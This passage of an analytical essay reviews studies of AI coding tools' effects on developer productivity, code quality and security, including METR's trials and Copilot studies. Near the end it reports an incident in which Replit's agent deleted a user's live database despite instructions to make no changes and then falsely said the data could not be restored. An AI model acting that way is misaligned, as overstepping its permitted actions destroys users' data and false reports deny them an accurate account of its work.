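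The J-curve makes the amplifier thesis harder to test. A team that does worse after adopting AI could be a weak team whose problems AI has magnified or a strong team in the dip, and DORA says nobody can predict how deep or long the dip will be. The guide says that when companies get poor returns, "the failure rarely stems from the technology itself." Google sells the technology, so this claim needs more evidence than the guide offers.

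A better test would classify teams as strong or weak before they adopt AI and then follow them. Faros did something like this with data from its platform. It found no evidence that strong engineering before AI protected organizations from the decline in quality that came with heavy use. Across all teams, bugs per developer rose by 54%.

Neither Faros nor DORA's survey showed that strong teams were protected from instability, so the two disagree less than Faros suggests. Faros attributes the conflict it sees to the difference between what people say in surveys and what their systems record.

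AI would also fit the literal meaning of an amplifier if it made strong and weak teams worse by the same percentage. Suppose a strong team has two bugs per developer and a weak team has ten. If both figures rise by 54%, the strong team has about 3 and the weak team about 15, and the difference grows from 8 to about 12. The strong team still has far fewer bugs, but it hasn't gained from AI on this measure.

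Data on the amount of work show a much wider gap. CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies, and its 2026 figures cover 28 million workflows. According to Meiss's summary in *Don't Panic* (2026), throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the increase was in the top 5% of teams. The median team gained 4% and the bottom quarter gained nothing. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which covers 670 companies, likewise describes returns as "diverging".

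CircleCI's figures show how an average can mislead, since hardly any team had a gain close to the 59% average. They are weaker evidence about AI, because if the top 5% are the teams with the most activity at the end of the year, that group will include many that grew quickly for whatever reason. An agent that runs the tests 20 times while fixing one bug may also add a lot of activity without producing more software.

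### Early experiments on experience

In 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT published one of the first experiments with individual developers, in which 95 freelance programmers wrote a small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it, and the less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more.

A larger study by Kevin Cui and colleagues gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Among the 4,867 developers, those with access completed about 26% more pull requests, though the true effect could plausibly range from 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, output rose by 27% to 39% among newer employees and by 8% to 13% among those who had been there longer.

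These results fit the idea that AI helps less skilled developers most, but only in the amount of work they do. The tools studied also mainly completed lines of code, which helps most with details an experienced developer already knows, such as the exact wording of a command. There is much less evidence on whether AI narrows the gap in quality. In the security experiment by Jost and colleagues, more experienced developers wrote more secure code and AI made no significant difference, which fits neither prediction.

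### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, tested 16 experienced open-source developers on projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most developers used Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought afterward that AI had made them about 20% faster. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and a typical developer would guess that AI had saved 18 minutes.

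Developers' survey answers are weak evidence that AI makes them more productive. More than 80% of DORA's respondents believed that it had, but METR's developers would have said the same, and they were wrong. DORA's respondents may still be right, since few of them, unlike METR's developers, were maintaining a large project they had known for years.

The slowdown itself is now mostly history. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates, in which a negative number means that AI saved time:

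| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates are consistent with AI having made no difference. Their intervals overlap far too much to conclude that the returning developers gained more because they had more practice.

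METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

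Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of the time on eight tasks and 90% on two others of the same length. The average saving is 22%, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the measured saving will be only 5%. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers couldn't say how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

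METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The trial also predates the models of autumn 2026, which can often finish work that takes a person a day or more.

Using the same data, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI made the whole group about 6% faster and the developer who gained most 25% faster. The gain was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so they had some idea of where AI would help, even if they may have overestimated how much. Nearly all of them were experienced, so the trial can't show whether beginners gain more.

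Both trials measured speed. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. If AI led someone to write more tests, the task would take longer but the code might be better. If it led them to skip the documentation, the task could take less time and the work could be worse.

### Who does the extra work

A developer who gets faster can make another developer slower. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in Microsoft-owned open-source projects in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 that officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C, over the year before the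 release and the year after.

Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the other projects. They also needed 2.4% more rework per pull request, measured as commits that developers added after submitting the request. That increase is small, and it could also mean that reviewers had become stricter.

The changes for individuals were much larger. Xu and colleagues sorted 1,699 contributors by how many commits they had made before Copilot. The least active quarter went on to make 43.5% more commits and 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, whom the researchers call core developers, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests.

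On this evidence, Copilot narrowed the gap in output, partly by reducing the strongest developers' output. Xu and colleagues think that core developers had less time for their own code because they were checking everyone else's. The numbers don't fit this explanation well. By the paper's estimate, a typical core developer at Microsoft reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Each extra review would have to take as much time as about 16 commits, which seems far too much unless the reviews were exceptionally hard. The same developers submitted only nine fewer pull requests a year, from a baseline of 160, so they may mostly have divided their work into fewer commits.

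Some of the change may have nothing to do with Copilot. People who are unusually active one year tend to be less active the next, for instance because they have finished a big feature, and people who did very little tend to do more. Output would therefore fall at the top and rise at the bottom even without Copilot. Comparing core developers in supported languages with core developers in other languages would remove the problem, but it is unclear from the paper's equations whether the researchers did this.

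Xu and colleagues also couldn't observe who used Copilot, so they assumed that people who worked on Microsoft's projects were more likely to have access to the preview. The 2021 tool only suggested code as people typed. An agent can produce a whole pull request for someone who has never read the project, so the burden on core developers may well be greater now, but that is a guess based on evidence from a different kind of tool.

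### Why beginners and strong teams can both gain most

Newer developers gained most in the early experiments, while the best-run organizations gained most in DORA's survey. These results are compatible because a beginner can work in a strong team. Suppose a new developer uses AI to write twice as many changes. In a team with good tests and patient reviewers, colleagues fix the mistakes and the company gets more working software. In a small shop without those checks, the same developer's mistakes go straight to customers, so the shop gains little from the extra output.

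In the first case, the beginner's gain depends on other people's work, and a study that measures only the beginner's output leaves that work out. Xu and colleagues tried to measure both the gain and the work, which makes their study valuable even if its figures are shaky.

The move from line completion to agents may also have changed who benefits. Line completion supplies knowledge that beginners lack. An agent supplies much more of it, but somebody still has to decide what to build and notice when the result is wrong. Experienced developers do this better, so agents could shift the advantage back to them. This is plausible but not established, because the large experiments on the effect of experience have not yet been repeated with agents.

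### People who couldn't program before

The strongest evidence that AI improves the work of the least skilled comes from people who had never written code. In a 2024 experiment, Boston Consulting Group had its consultants write Python code to merge and clean two sets of data, a job data scientists normally do. Consultants who used GPT-4 averaged 86% of the score of the firm's data scientists, 49 percentage points higher than consultants without AI. GPT-4 users with no coding experience reached 84%.

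That huge gain left almost no gap between beginners and people with some coding experience. The firm advises other companies on AI, so it has an interest in the result. More importantly, somebody else had defined the task, and experts could grade the answer immediately. The consultants didn't have to keep a program running for months or protect it from attackers.

Public websites are harder. In early 2025, Matt Palmer and a colleague at Replit, which makes an AI tool for building software, examined 1,645 applications made with its competitor Lovable. In 170 of them, about 10%, anyone could read data such as users' names and email addresses, because the database had no proper rules about who could see what. They searched from outside for only one kind of mistake, so 10% is a minimum. Deng and colleagues found broken access control far more often in their full audit.

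It isn't clear how many of these applications came from people who couldn't program, since professionals use the same tools. But a professional may at least know that a database needs such rules. For everyone else, the result depends almost entirely on what the tool does without being asked.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who isn't a professional developer, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. It then reported that the data couldn't be restored, which was false. A developer would probably have kept the live data separate from the copy used for testing, and would have tried to restore it before accepting that report. Replit responded by separating the two databases automatically. This clearly raises the minimum level of protection, because it covers people who have never heard of the practice,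 but it adds little for those who already followed it.

There is very little evidence on how long such software lasts. Only about one in nine of the agent-built projects that Deng and colleagues collected was a live web application. Many of the others may have been experiments, or private tools that worked as needed on somebody's laptop.

A better study would follow a few hundred non-programmers for a year and record which of their programs people still used, what broke, and who repaired it. Counting only live applications would miss a spreadsheet tool that saves its owner an hour a week. It would also treat an abandoned sign-up page that still holds people's addresses as a success.
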